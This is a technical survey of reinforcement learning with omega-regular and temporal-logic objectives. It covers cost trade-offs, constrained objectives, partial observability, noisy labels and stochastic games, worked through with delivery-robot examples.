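A policy can satisfy its formula with probability 1 and still be useless. A policy that docks every ten steps, one that docks every million steps, and one that doubles its waiting time after each visit all satisfy GF charger with probability 1. Maximizing this probability also favors a policy that succeeds with probability 0.995 over one that succeeds with probability 0.99, even if the first uses eight times the energy. If someone permanently locks the mailroom, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying GF mailroom ∧ GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell, so driving into the stairwell scores no worse than avoiding it.

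Combining the task and the costs into one number can have odd results. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, give the example of sending a packet between two computers. On one route a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the other a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. Only the second route can be safe. But if cost R accrues after every delivery and cost S after every theft, the second route has a lower average cost only if R exceeds S, so the designer would have to assign a higher cost to a delivery than to a theft.

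### Three routes and three answers

Suppose a robot can pursue GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell by three routes, each with a single risk of falling at the start.

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Average energy per step | Share of time at a charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.995 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | 0.99 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ramp | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

A user who wants the highest probability of satisfying the formula, with energy only as a tie-breaker, gets the lift. One who wants the least energy at a probability of at least 0.99 gets the corridor, and one who wants the most time at a charger gets the ramp.

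If the second user accepts a success probability of 0.945, the ramp is too risky and the corridor is safer than necessary. The robot does better by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between them. It then succeeds with probability 0.945 and uses 3 units of energy on average.

### Least cost among the most reliable policies

Voloshin and colleagues minimize J + λg over the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. J is the expected total cost until the run settles in its final recurrent set, g is the average cost per step, and λ sets their relative weight. J and g cover only the runs that satisfy the formula, so a robot that drains its battery in a dead end adds nothing to either.

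The algorithm samples every action in every product state until it has identified which transitions exist, which requires a known lower bound on p_min. It then finds the accepting end components, computes a low-cost policy inside each, computes a low-cost policy for reaching them that keeps the satisfaction probability high, and joins these policies.

The lowest-cost behaviour inside an accepting end component may never take an accepting transition. In one example, a loop between two states costs 4 per step but never visits the accepting state, while choosing at random among all allowed actions costs 5 per step and visits it infinitely often. The algorithm follows the lower-cost loop but takes a random action with a small probability η, which satisfies the formula with probability 1 at a cost just above 4. Reducing η always lowers the cost, so there is no lowest-cost policy among those that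 satisfy the formula with probability 1, but their cost can be arbitrarily close to 4.

Minimizing the average cost per step can make a robot slower. Suppose resting costs 1 per step, and a round trip to the charger takes two steps that cost 5 each. A robot that rests for n steps between trips has an average cost of (n + 10)/(n + 2) per step, which is 5 for n = 0, 1.8 for n = 8 and 1.008 for n = 998. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013), which assumes a known model, instead minimizes the expected cost between consecutive occurrences of a chosen event. If that event is a charger visit, the cost is n + 10, so the robot does not rest.

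Voloshin and colleagues point out a related problem with tasks that only require something to happen "eventually". Any policy that keeps trying every action will succeed at such a task, so their own policy may take exponential time to complete a single loop between office and coffee room. They suggest writing a deadline into the formula or choosing costs that favour fast loops. Changing the costs cannot reduce the satisfaction probability, because the costs are used only to choose among policies that maximize it.

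With high confidence, the algorithm returns a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε_φ of the maximum. One term in the required number of samples grows as 1/ε_φ⁴, so tightening ε_φ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that term by 10,000. In a Pacman game, just finding the accepting end components required about 350 samples of each state-action pair in theory, but 11 per pair were enough for a good policy.

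The theorem also states that the policy's cost is within ε_V of the optimal cost, in either direction. In general, only the upper bound can hold. Suppose the lift and the corridor differ in satisfaction probability by one in a billion. The sample bound does not depend on this difference, so the learner cannot determine which route is more reliable, or whether the optimal energy use is 40 or 5. It can still avoid costing noticeably more than the optimum by choosing the corridor, which satisfies the upper bound in both cases.

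### Lexicographic objectives

A lexicographic order ranks policies by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. Voloshin and colleagues use such an order with cost second, and in the omega-regular reward machines described earlier, discounted reward comes second. In *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) study problems in which every objective is omega-regular. They translate either a lexicographic order or a weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities into a single reward, and implement both translations in Mungojerrie.

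A weighted sum of the objectives reproduces their lexicographic order once the weight on the first objective exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the unknown environment, as with the reward f in omega-regular reward machines.

Kazemi and colleagues give satisfying the formula priority over maximizing an average reward. Under the restrictions of their basic method, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so if any policy can satisfy the formula, the agent maximizes its average reward among the policies that satisfy it with probability 1.

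For GF charger, this requirement barely lowers the average reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for sorting mail, and a trip to the charger takes 20 steps. With a trip after every 1,000 steps of sorting, it averages about 0.98. If it doubles the sorting time after each trip, it averages exactly 1 and still visits the charger infinitely often. This policy needs unlimited memory to track the growing intervals, but a finite-memory policy can come as close to 1 as desired. Kazemi and colleagues allow their reward machines a component that changes state at random, independently of the environment, which can act as a timer for the robot's trips. Their method learns without resets and converges, but a user who wants regular charging has to put a deadline in the formula.

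### A required probability for safety

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, separate what the agent should achieve from what it must not risk. Given two omega-regular languages L and L′ and a threshold p, the problem is to

maximize P(L) subject to P(L′) ≥ p.

In their first example, action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time, while action b enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. The policy most likely to satisfy "reach the target and never enter an unsafe state" takes b, since b succeeds slightly more often. The policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the target, subject to staying safe with probability at least 0.9, takes b with probability 1/4. Its risk is 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.1, the maximum allowed. No single omega-regular objective can require this mixture, because such an objective always has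 a deterministic optimal policy.

Sometimes the agent must randomize once and then stick to the result. Suppose L is GF charger, and L′, which requires the robot to eventually leave the charger free forever, must hold with probability at least 0.9. A memoryless policy with a positive chance of returning to the charger almost surely returns infinitely often, so only a memoryless policy that never returns meets the constraint, and it satisfies L with probability 0. If the robot instead decides at the start, with probability 0.1, to keep visiting the charger forever, and otherwise leaves for good, it satisfies L with probability 0.1 and L′ with probability 0.9.

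Wagner and colleagues prove that, if any policy meets the constraint, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most two memoryless policies on the product of the MDP with automata for both languages. A coin toss at the start selects which one the robot follows. If p = 1, the toss isn't needed. For smaller p, the mixture meets the constraint, but the selected policy may not. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each toss once, about 100 would follow a policy that is certain to violate L′. Users who find this unacceptable can require p = 1.

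When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the mixture. Wagner and colleagues assume that the maximal end components form a graph without cycles, so a run that leaves one never returns. This fails in some MDPs, for example when an exit leads to a dead end half the time and back to the component otherwise. Under the assumption, the program can use one variable for the probability of taking each exit and two for the probability of staying in a component forever, one for runs that settle where they satisfy the objective and one for runs that settle where they satisfy the constraint. For each component, the probability of entering must equal the probability of staying plus the probability of leaving.

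In their worked example the threshold is again 0.9. Action a leads with probability 0.75 to a region where the agent can satisfy both languages, and otherwise to a region that satisfies neither. Action b leads to a region that satisfies only the constraint, and from there the agent can move to one that satisfies only the objective. Taking a with probability x violates the constraint with probability 0.25x, so x can be at most 0.4, which satisfies the objective with probability 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.3. Using the allowed 0.1 violation probability to move from the constraint region to the objective region would satisfy the objective with probability only 0.1. The program's solution is therefore to take a with probability 0.4, and otherwise to take b and stay in the constraint region.

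### What survives when the model is unknown

Wagner and colleagues have the agent explore so that it almost surely tries every action in every state infinitely often. They estimate the transition probabilities and solve the linear program for the estimated model. The constraint violation and the shortfall in the objective both converge to zero with probability 1. There is no PAC guarantee, because setting p = 0 gives the unconstrained problem, which has none.

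The linear program may have no solution if the threshold equals the best achievable probability. Suppose p is 0.9 and the safest policy satisfies L′ with probability 0.9. However many samples the learner has, its estimate of that probability will be slightly below 0.9 about half the time. No policy in the estimated model then meets the constraint, and Wagner and colleagues do not specify what the algorithm should do. A threshold slightly below the best achievable probability avoids the problem once the estimates are accurate enough.

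*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that maximizes the expected payoff while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state below a threshold. If no policy can do this, RAlph first minimizes that probability, then maximizes the payoff among the policies that achieve the minimum. It plans during the run by building a search tree and solving a linear program over it.

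Le and colleagues' translation into average reward also fails with constraints if a designer applies it separately to the objective and the constraint. Suppose the objective is GF charger, the constraint is GF mailroom with probability 1, and the robot can stay in either room or move between them. Each reward machine gives the robot reward only for following one prescribed loop, which here means staying in the charger room for the objective's machine and staying in the mailroom for the constraint's. A robot that keeps moving between the rooms satisfies both formulas but gets no reward from either machine.

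Wagner and colleagues fix this by adding actions that let the agent announce the end component it will stay in. Both machines then evaluate the agent on the same announced component, which may be accepting for both languages. Removing the announcements from any optimal policy for this constrained average-reward problem gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

These theorems cover finite environments. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi report that existing learning methods for LTL perform poorly in complex continuous environments. They propose a method for sequences of goals with safety constraints that change over time.

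### When no policy can satisfy the formula

If the mailroom is locked, the user probably still wants the robot to charge and avoid the stairwell. In *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints*, Mingyu Cai and colleagues (2023) relax the product MDP so that the automaton can advance even when the robot does not produce the required label, at a cost that measures the violation. They then use linear programs to weigh together the satisfaction probability in the relaxed product, the violation cost, and energy or other running costs.

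Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for skipping the mailroom and 100 for entering the stairwell. It then patrols the charger, skips the mailroom for a penalty of 1 per round, and stays out of the stairwell. If the penalties were reversed, it might enter the stairwell once to avoid the mailroom penalty on every round. The formula does not determine which violation is worse, so the designer has to decide.

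Hahn and colleagues suggest using omega-regular reward machines for a similar purpose. The agent may rewrite some observations before the automaton reads them, incurring a cost each time, and has to satisfy the formula while minimizing the discounted sum of the costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 shrinks to about 0.00004 if the rewrite happens 1,000 steps later, so an agent that must falsify "mailroom" infinitely often will put off each rewrite as long as it can.

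### Time spent in good states

In the models so far, every step takes the same amount of time. In a continuous-time MDP, the time the robot stays in a state is exponentially distributed, with a rate that depends on the state and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP*, Falah, Guha and Trivedi (2023) distinguish two meanings of a Büchi objective for these models. Under the satisfaction semantics, the agent maximizes the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often. Under the expectation semantics, it maximizes the long-run expected share of time spent in them.

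Their example is a Mars mission that must visit at least one of two zones of interest infinitely often and avoid a crevasse. The safe plan alternates between a safe zone and a zone of interest and succeeds with certainty. The risky plan goes directly to a zone of interest, where the explorer can stay, but has a small probability of ending in the crevasse. For a single rover, the satisfaction semantics selects the safe plan, however small the risk. For a fleet of drones, where losing some is acceptable, the expectation semantics selects the risky plan. If the safe plan spends half its time in the zone of interest and the risky plan succeeds with probability 0.9, the expected shares of time in a zone of interest are 0.5 and 0.9. An earlier section treated this preference for the risky plan as an error caused by giving one unit of reward per accepting transition, but here the user wants it.

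The two meanings also treat durations differently. Suppose a robot alternates between the hall, where it stays for an hour on average, and the charger, where it stays for a minute on average. It satisfies GF charger with probability 1, and would even if it stayed in the hall for a year at a time. Every second state it visits is the charger, but it spends only 1/61 of its time there.

To compare such states, a learner can use an imaginary clock that ticks 60 times an hour on average. At each tick the robot leaves the charger with probability 1 and the hall with probability 1/60. This conversion, called uniformization, gives an ordinary MDP in which the average number of ticks measures time.

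For the expectation semantics, a reward of 1 per unit of time in accepting states has the right average. Falah and colleagues show that the satisfaction semantics needs a different reward, and they use continuous-time Q-learning with both rewards. This algorithm multiplies a reward received at time t by e^(−αt). They prove that some schedules are optimal for every small enough α, and such a schedule also maximizes the average reward. How small α must be again depends on the unknown environment.

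The satisfaction probability depends only on which sequences an automaton accepts, but the time spent in accepting states also depends on how the automaton is built. An automaton for GF charger could enter an accepting state at the first "charger" label after each absence and then only at every tenth consecutive one, and still accept the same sequences as the one-state automaton. If all steps have equal length, the expected share of time in accepting states falls from 0.90 to about 0.09 for the ramp with the permanent dock at its end. It stays at 0.50 for the corridor if the robot there alternates between charger and hall. Under the expectation semantics, the robot would then take the corridor.

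## When the agent cannot observe the full state

In every method so far, the agent knows which state the environment is in and which labels hold there. A real delivery robot may be unable to tell two corridors apart, or it may misjudge from its camera images whether it has picked up the mail.

The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function Z, where Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. It can summarise everything it has done and observed in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. After action a and observation o, its new belief is

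b′(s′) = c · Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) · b(s),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the action leads, and Z gives more weight to states that explain the observation well. If the model is known, the best policy can depend on the belief alone. But even an environment with two states has infinitely many beliefs.

### A detector that is right nine times out of ten

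Uncertain labels cause trouble even when the robot knows its exact position, because the automaton reads labels. Suppose the robot must pick up the mail and then hand it over, so the formula is F(mail ∧ F delivered). Its gripper picks up the mail half the time. The handover also works half the time if the robot holds the mail, and never works otherwise. After each attempt, a detector answers "yes" or "no" and is right with probability 0.9.

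If the detector outputs "yes" in the mailroom, the robot holds the mail with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This equals the detector's accuracy only because the gripper works half the time. If the gripper worked one time in ten, the probability after a "yes" would be 0.5.

The robot then drives to the office, attempts the handover and gets a second "yes":

| Automaton state | Belief after the first "yes" | Belief after the second "yes" |
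|---|---|---|
| no mail | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| holding the mail | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| delivered | 0 | 0.88 |

A robot that feeds the raw answers to its automaton would treat the task as finished, although it has failed in 12% of such runs. The second answer also makes the first more likely to be correct, since a robot without mail would seldom get a "yes" in the office.

For formulas over infinite runs, even rare detection errors can make the estimated satisfaction probability completely wrong. Suppose the detector wrongly reports "charger" in one step out of ten. If a robot stays in the hall forever, the automaton for GF charger still takes accepting transitions infinitely often, so the estimated satisfaction probability is 1 when the true probability is 0. If the detector wrongly reports "stairwell" equally often, the automaton for G ¬stairwell enters its sink within ten steps in 65% of runs, even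 if the robot never enters the stairwell.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that a task with uncertain labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment state and the reward-machine state. The same limits therefore apply to hidden states and uncertain labels.

### What no algorithm can compute

In a fully observed MDP with known probabilities, an algorithm can compute the maximum satisfaction probability in polynomial time. In a POMDP, no algorithm can even approximate it reliably. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, recall this result, which goes back to Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon. It applies even to an agent that observes nothing, whose plan is a list of actions. Suppose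 we know that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.9 or every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.1. No algorithm can always determine which is true, and the same holds if we replace 0.9 and 0.1 with 1 − ε and ε, for any ε between 0 and one half.

A program can try all plans of one step, then of two steps and so on, to find better and better lower bounds. But no method can always supply upper bounds that converge to the same value, because combining them with the lower bounds would answer the question. This obstacle remains even when the program has the exact model, unlike the one in the two-button lobby, where the learner had too few samples.

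Some weaker questions are decidable, such as whether a policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, or with any probability above 0. The answers depend on the formula and on whether the policy may use unlimited memory:

| Question | Any policy | Policies with finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| GF b with probability 1 | decidable | decidable |
| GF b with probability above 0 | undecidable | decidable |
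| FG b with probability 1 | undecidable | decidable |
| FG b with probability above 0 | decidable | decidable |
| any omega-regular objective, with probability 1 or above 0 | undecidable | decidable |
| probability at least λ, for a given λ between 0 and 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

Chatterjee and colleagues contributed the results for finite memory, which they argue are the ones that matter in practice because every controller that someone can build has finite memory. The decidable questions take exponential time in the worst case. If a suitable finite-memory policy exists, one exists with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory states, where |S| is the number of environment states and d measures the complexity of the objective. For GF b and FG b, d is 2, so with ten environment states the bound is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The last row of the table shows that restricting the memory does not make the satisfaction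 probability computable, and this is the quantity that the methods in this report try to maximize.

To satisfy GF b with probability 1, the policy only has to remember which states are currently possible, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is not enough for FG b. For example, suppose a robot moves between places 1 and 2 and should bump into a wall only finitely often. Going left from place 1 or right from place 2 takes it to the other place, and a wrong move bumps it into the wall. Either move from the wall takes it to place 1 or place 2 with equal probability. The robot cannot observe where it is or whether it has hit the wall. If it simply alternates between left and right, its moves eventually match its position and it never bumps again. But the set of possible states soon becomes "place 1, place 2 or the wall" and never changes, so a policy that remembers only this set has to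 choose between left and right with the same probabilities at every step from then on. Such a policy bumps into the wall infinitely often, whether or not it randomizes.

### Planning with beliefs

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, look for lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of satisfying the formula despite these limits. They combine the POMDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the belief covers pairs of environment state and automaton state, and the labels may be hidden. They compute the accepting end components as if the agent could observe the full state. Reaching one gives a reward of 1 and ends the run.

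An existing solver, SARSOP, then maximizes the expected reward. A fixed plan has a value in each hidden state, so its value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief's probabilities. SARSOP stores many plans as lists of these values and uses the best plan at each belief, which gives a lower bound on the optimal value. It also uses an upper bound to direct its search to beliefs that a good policy could reach.

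The method found a lower bound of 0.979 with a gap of 0.0009 in 87 seconds on a task with 12,545 states, in which a rover must collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and leave. A task in which a drone had to cross a 7 × 7 area undetected was harder, although it had only 2,402 states. The solver ran out of memory after three and a half hours, with a lower bound of 0.94 and a gap of 0.019. Bouton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the belief spreading over many possible positions of the opponent.

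They set the discount factor to one so that the value equals a probability. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is then no longer guaranteed to close, because an upper bound that starts at 1 can stay there, as the inflated values did in the loop between the hall and the charging mat. Bouton and colleagues write that unlimited time would allow any precision, but no solver can reach a chosen precision in finite time on every POMDP.

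A more serious problem is that the best expected reward can exceed the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, although Bouton and colleagues state as a theorem that the two are equal. Inside an accepting end component, an agent that sees the state can succeed with certainty, but one that doesn't may be unable to. Suppose the hall and the charger look the same to the robot. It must drive forward from the hall to reach the charger, but driving forward at the charger takes it down the stairwell. If it does not know which of the two places it is in, no policy is certain to satisfy GF charger, yet the method gives it the full reward.

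*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives a small POMDP in which this method returns a satisfaction probability of 1 but its policy achieves 0. Most of the experiments by Bouton and colleagues avoid this problem because the tasks end with an irreversible event, such as reaching the exit with a good rock. In one of those cases they simulated 10,000 runs, and the success rate matched the lower bound of about 0.90.

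### Rewards that only count certain success

Zhou and colleagues repair the reward by asking whether an agent can satisfy a Büchi condition with probability 1, the one decidable question that helps here. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each is. Their program therefore builds a finite model in which each state is a set of states the agent might be in. It then searches the model for winning sets, from which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 whichever member is the true state.

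The reward for a belief is the largest probability that the belief assigns to any single winning set. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.5 that it is in a room where always going left succeeds, and with probability 0.3 that it is in a room where always going right succeeds. The reward is 0.5 rather than the sum, 0.8, because no single policy works in both rooms.

A planner then simulates possible futures from the current belief and searches for beliefs with a high reward. It can stop and follow the certified policy, or continue if more information would help. In one example, the belief gives a winning state a probability of 0.1, but one more action raises this to 0.73, so the agent should not stop yet. In the POMDP on which the older method failed, the planner found a policy with a certified probability of at least 0.8.

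The certificates are valid lower bounds, but they can be lower than necessary because the product with an LDBA can have a lower maximum probability than the formula. Zhou and colleagues claim that the two maxima are equal, which is true in an MDP but not always in a POMDP. Suppose a trapdoor drops the robot at random into one of two closed rooms that look alike, and only one of them has a charger. The formula FG charger ∨ FG ¬charger holds with certainty. But a typical LDBA makes the robot jump to one disjunct, and it chooses the wrong one in half the runs, so the product's maximum is 0.5. In an MDP, the robot could wait until it saw which room it was in and then make the right jump, but here it cannot tell the rooms apart. The deterministic automata of Bouton and colleagues avoid this problem because they need no jumps.

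The method handled products with up to 43,200 states, and each of its two stages took about three minutes on the largest. The quality of the policies varied widely:

| Task | Grid size | Product states | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit a goal again and again, avoid traps | 50 × 50 | 5,000 | 0.530 |
| same task | 100 × 100 | 20,000 | 0.308 |
| same task | 120 × 120 | 28,800 | 0.058 |
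| reach the goal once, avoid traps | 120 × 120 | 43,200 | 0.000 |

The last task is easier than the one above it because any run that visits the goal infinitely often also visits it once. Its best probability must be at least as high, so the 0.000 comes from a search that did not go deep enough. A low certified number may therefore be due more to the planner's limits than to the environment.

### Controllers with a fixed amount of memory

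Instead of beliefs, the agent can use a finite-state controller. It has k memory nodes, a rule that maps the current node and observation to a distribution over actions, and a rule for moving to the next node. Combining the controller with a known POMDP gives a Markov chain, so a program can compute the exact probability of satisfying the formula, as it does for a policy in a known MDP.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives an example in which three states look the same and the agent has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. A two-node controller can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement. Nobody can compute in general how many nodes a task needs, and Zhou and colleagues point out that results are sensitive to the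 number.

Carr and colleagues let a recurrent neural network find the memory. Such a network carries a list of numbers from step to step, which it can adjust to store whatever is useful about the past. Their procedure turns the network into a controller and improves it in a loop, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the way to connect training with verification:

1. A small extra network compresses the memory into B numbers, each of which can only be −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3ᴮ memory nodes, and simulated runs show which of them occur and how they follow one another.
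2. A model checker computes the satisfaction probability of the resulting controller and, if it is too low, lists the critical combinations of state and memory node.
3. If the controller acts almost at random in those places, the network needs more training there. If it acts decisively but wrongly, the program allows more memory nodes.

For the extra training, the program trains the network to imitate, from the critical states, a policy that can see the true state. Such a policy never needs to look for information. If a sign in the lobby tells the robot which button leads to the charger, the policy presses the right button without going to the sign, so the network doesn't learn to read the sign. Carr and colleagues don't claim that the procedure reaches the optimum.

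In tests where an agent had to avoid moving obstacles until it reached a target, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92 on a 4 × 4 grid, compared with 0.93 for a conventional solver. The conventional solver ran out of memory on the next larger grid. The new method solved even the largest grid, which had 160,000 states, reaching 0.98 in a little over two hours with a controller of nine memory nodes. According to the paper's summary, the results are within 2% of the optimum, but this holds only for the smaller problems. On two larger problems where the aim was to minimize a cost, the controller's results were about 10% and 9% above the best known value.

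The probability from the model checker is exact for the extracted controller, not for the neural network, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the controller.

### Learning when the labels are uncertain

Hasanbeig and colleagues consider a special case of uncertain labels, in which a state's labels are drawn at random on each visit. For example, a user may be in a given room with probability 0.3 whenever the robot enters. The robot does not know this probability, but it observes its own position and the current labels correctly. Including the labels in the product state therefore gives an ordinary MDP, so the results for learning in an unknown MDP still apply. On a ten-by-ten grid with randomly appearing users, targets and obstacles, Q-learning found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 after 260,000 episodes, which took about half an hour.

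This assumes that each draw is independent of earlier ones. If a user who enters a room stays there for an hour, the last label the robot saw there helps predict the next one. The user's position is then a hidden part of the state, and the problem is a POMDP again.

Li and colleagues treat the general case, in which the agent never sees the true labels and has only a fallible model of them, such as a classifier. They compare three ways to estimate the state of the reward machine:

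- "Naive" feeds the classifier's most likely labels to the machine.
- "Independent belief updating" keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the classifier's probability for each label.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" uses a neural network that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history.

In one example, a robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. For one cell, the classifier gives a 0.3 probability of gold. If the robot digs there twice, independent updating raises its estimated probability of having gold to 0.51. After k attempts the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.97 for ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell contains either gold or pyrite however often the robot digs. The agent that used independent updating learned to dig repeatedly in the same place. The naive agent dug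 in a pyrite cell to which the classifier gave a 0.6 probability of gold, and then drove to the depot.

Treating labels as independent can also make the belief too low. In the mail example, the robot holds the mail with probability 0.9 after the first "yes" and has delivered it with probability 0.88 after the second. Independent updating multiplies these probabilities and gets 0.79, although a delivery already implies that the robot held the mail. Li and colleagues call a method consistent if it returns the exact belief when its model is perfect. All three methods are consistent in fully observed environments, but only the third is consistent in POMDPs.

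In the experiments, each averaged over eight runs, the third method learned nearly as fast as an agent with access to the true labels, while a recurrent network that ignored the reward machine made little progress. In a driving task, the naive agent learned to reverse through red lights because its forward-facing camera could not see them. In a cleaning task, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen was clean rose by itself.

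The third method needs training histories labeled with the true machine states, and Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes per environment. If an important event is rare, the histories may contain too few examples of it. The agent also needs the true rewards during training, but not afterwards. It maximizes discounted reward, so the preference for speed remains.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) assume noisy rewards rather than noisy labels. Their algorithm infers the smallest reward machine that explains the rewards received so far, and it converges to an optimal policy. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) covers both learning and running a reward machine under noise, for tasks that end in success or irreversible failure.

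*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately adds uncertainty. It maximizes the probability that a run satisfies the formula when random disturbances affect measured quantities such as distance, so a narrow success counts for less than a clear one. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always passes an obstacle so closely that it would succeed under only 60% of the disturbances, while another passes at a safe distance in 90% of runs and hits the obstacle in the rest. Without disturbances, the first satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the second scores higher on the modified objective, with about 0.9 against 0.6. A designer who expects real disturbances of that size would want this result.

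### What remains when the model is unknown

Bouton and colleagues' planner, Zhou and colleagues' certificates and Carr and colleagues' model checking all require knowing the transition and observation probabilities, or at least which of them are zero. Zhou and colleagues leave learning without a model to future work.

A known lower bound on p_min, the usual remedy when the MDP is unknown, does not carry over easily to POMDPs. It relies on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which the agent cannot do if it cannot recognise the state. A simulator that reveals the true state during training removes this difficulty, and the method of Li and colleagues relies on similar access to the ground truth.

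Testing a finished policy is easier for tasks that end, because the number of runs needed does not depend on what the policy can observe. But the tester has to know which runs succeeded. If the only evidence is a detector that is right 90% of the time, and the policy's satisfaction probability is p, the detector reports success in a fraction 0.1 + 0.8p of runs, so a fraction of 0.82 means that p is 0.9.

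This correction assumes that the detector has the same error rate whatever the policy does. A policy trained with that detector may have found the places where the detector fails. For example, the naive robot at the pyrite cell would never deliver any gold but would score 100% when tested with the detector.

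## Opponents and teammates in stochastic games

The faulty detector made mistakes at a fixed rate, but people and other robots react to what the robot does. A fixed probability cannot describe a colleague who blocks a doorway only when the robot approaches. A stochastic game models the other person or robot as a second player that chooses its own actions.

### The value of a game

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, divide the states into those where the controller chooses the action and those where an opponent does. After either choice, the transition function P draws the next state as in an MDP. The opponent wants the formula to fail. The value of the game is the highest satisfaction probability that the controller can secure against every opponent:

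max over μ, min over ν, of P(the run satisfies the formula),

where μ is the controller's policy and ν the opponent's. The opponent chooses ν knowing μ. For omega-regular objectives in finite games, the value stays the same if the opponent has to commit first.

In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot at the entrance of a building must satisfy the formula FG charging. If it goes down, it eventually reaches a charger with certainty, but the opponent can push it out to a workspace every time it returns. If it goes up, it gets stuck with probability 0.1 in a spot where it charges forever, and otherwise arrives at the same charger. Going down succeeds with probability 1 if nobody interferes but with probability 0 against the opponent, so the best policy goes up, and the value is 0.1.

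A policy chosen for the worst opponent can be less likely to succeed when the other player is harmless. Suppose that going up also ended in a stairwell half the time. It would still be the best policy against the opponent, but with a harmless colleague it would succeed with probability 0.5 instead of 1.

The opponent may also need memory, or at least randomness, to minimize the probability of satisfaction. Suppose the formula is (FG working ∧ GF charging) ∨ FG charging, and the robot has reached the charger, where it charges and works at once. The opponent can switch it off, so that it only charges until it turns itself on again, or push it out to the workspace, where it only works. If the opponent always switches it off, the robot charges forever. If the opponent always pushes it out, the robot works forever and returns to the charger infinitely often. Both outcomes satisfy the formula.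 An opponent who alternates, or who picks one of the two at random each time, violates both halves of the formula. Testing the robot only against opponents who make the same choice every time would therefore give a success probability of 1, although the worst case is 0.

A designer can limit the opponent by writing rules for it into the formula. In a pursuit game that Hahn and colleagues used to demonstrate Mungojerrie, the agent succeeds if its pursuer ever enters a trap square. Otherwise, the agent must enter the trap only finitely often and be at least five squares from the pursuer infinitely often. The learned policy mostly moves away from the pursuer. Such a formula also rewards an agent for forcing its opponent to break a rule, which the designer may not have intended.

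### Why a limit-deterministic automaton fails

In an MDP, an agent with a suitable LDBA can postpone the automaton's jump until the run has settled into its long-run behavior. Against an opponent, the run may never settle. For example, every sequence satisfies GF b ∨ FG ¬b. Suppose the opponent decides at each step whether b holds, and the LDBA has one jump for each half of the formula, as is typical. If the agent jumps to the part that checks GF b, the opponent keeps b false from then on. If it jumps to the part that checks FG ¬b, the opponent makes b true once more. If it never jumps, it takes no accepting transition. The product game therefore has value 0, although the formula has value 1.

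Here the mistake makes only the estimate wrong, because every policy succeeds. With a slightly different formula, it also leads the learner to choose a bad policy. Suppose a colleague sends requests, and the robot can deliver only what the colleague has requested. The formula FG ¬request ∨ GF delivery requires infinitely many deliveries if there are infinitely many requests. A robot that answers every request satisfies it with certainty. In the product with the LDBA, however, this policy has value 0, because the colleague stops requesting after a jump to GF delivery and sends another request after a jump to FG ¬request. Suppose there is also a chute that leads with probability 0.3 to a closed room where no requests arrive, and otherwise to a stairwell where requests keep arriving but the robot can deliver nothing. The learner takes the chute and succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 1.

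Abu Radi and colleagues explain that in such settings each guess of the automaton has to suit all possible futures. An automaton that is good for MDPs need not meet this condition. Mungojerrie accepts user-supplied automata for games but leaves users to make sure they are suitable.

### Automata that number their transitions

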